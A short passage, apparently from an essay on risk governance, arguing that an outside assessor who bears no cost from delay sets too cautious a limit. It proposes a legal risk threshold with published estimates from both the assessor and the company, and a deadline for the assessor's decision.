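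The other objection is that outsiders lose nothing by being too cautious. In the example, the assessor delays at any risk above 0.8%, and an assessor who felt no loss from delay would stop every project with any risk. The limit is the assessor's 0.8% if the company and the assessor must both agree before work proceeds, and the company's 20% if either can authorise it alone. Neither is close to 4%, the limit when everyone's losses are counted.

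This is a reason to prefer a legal limit on risk, like the one Lifland and colleagues describe, under which the assessor would judge only whether a project exceeds the limit. The assessor might still exaggerate the risk and the company might understate it, so both should publish their estimates and reasons before the decision. The law could also give the assessor a deadline, such as 60 days, and require a published estimate of what would be lost with each further month of delay.
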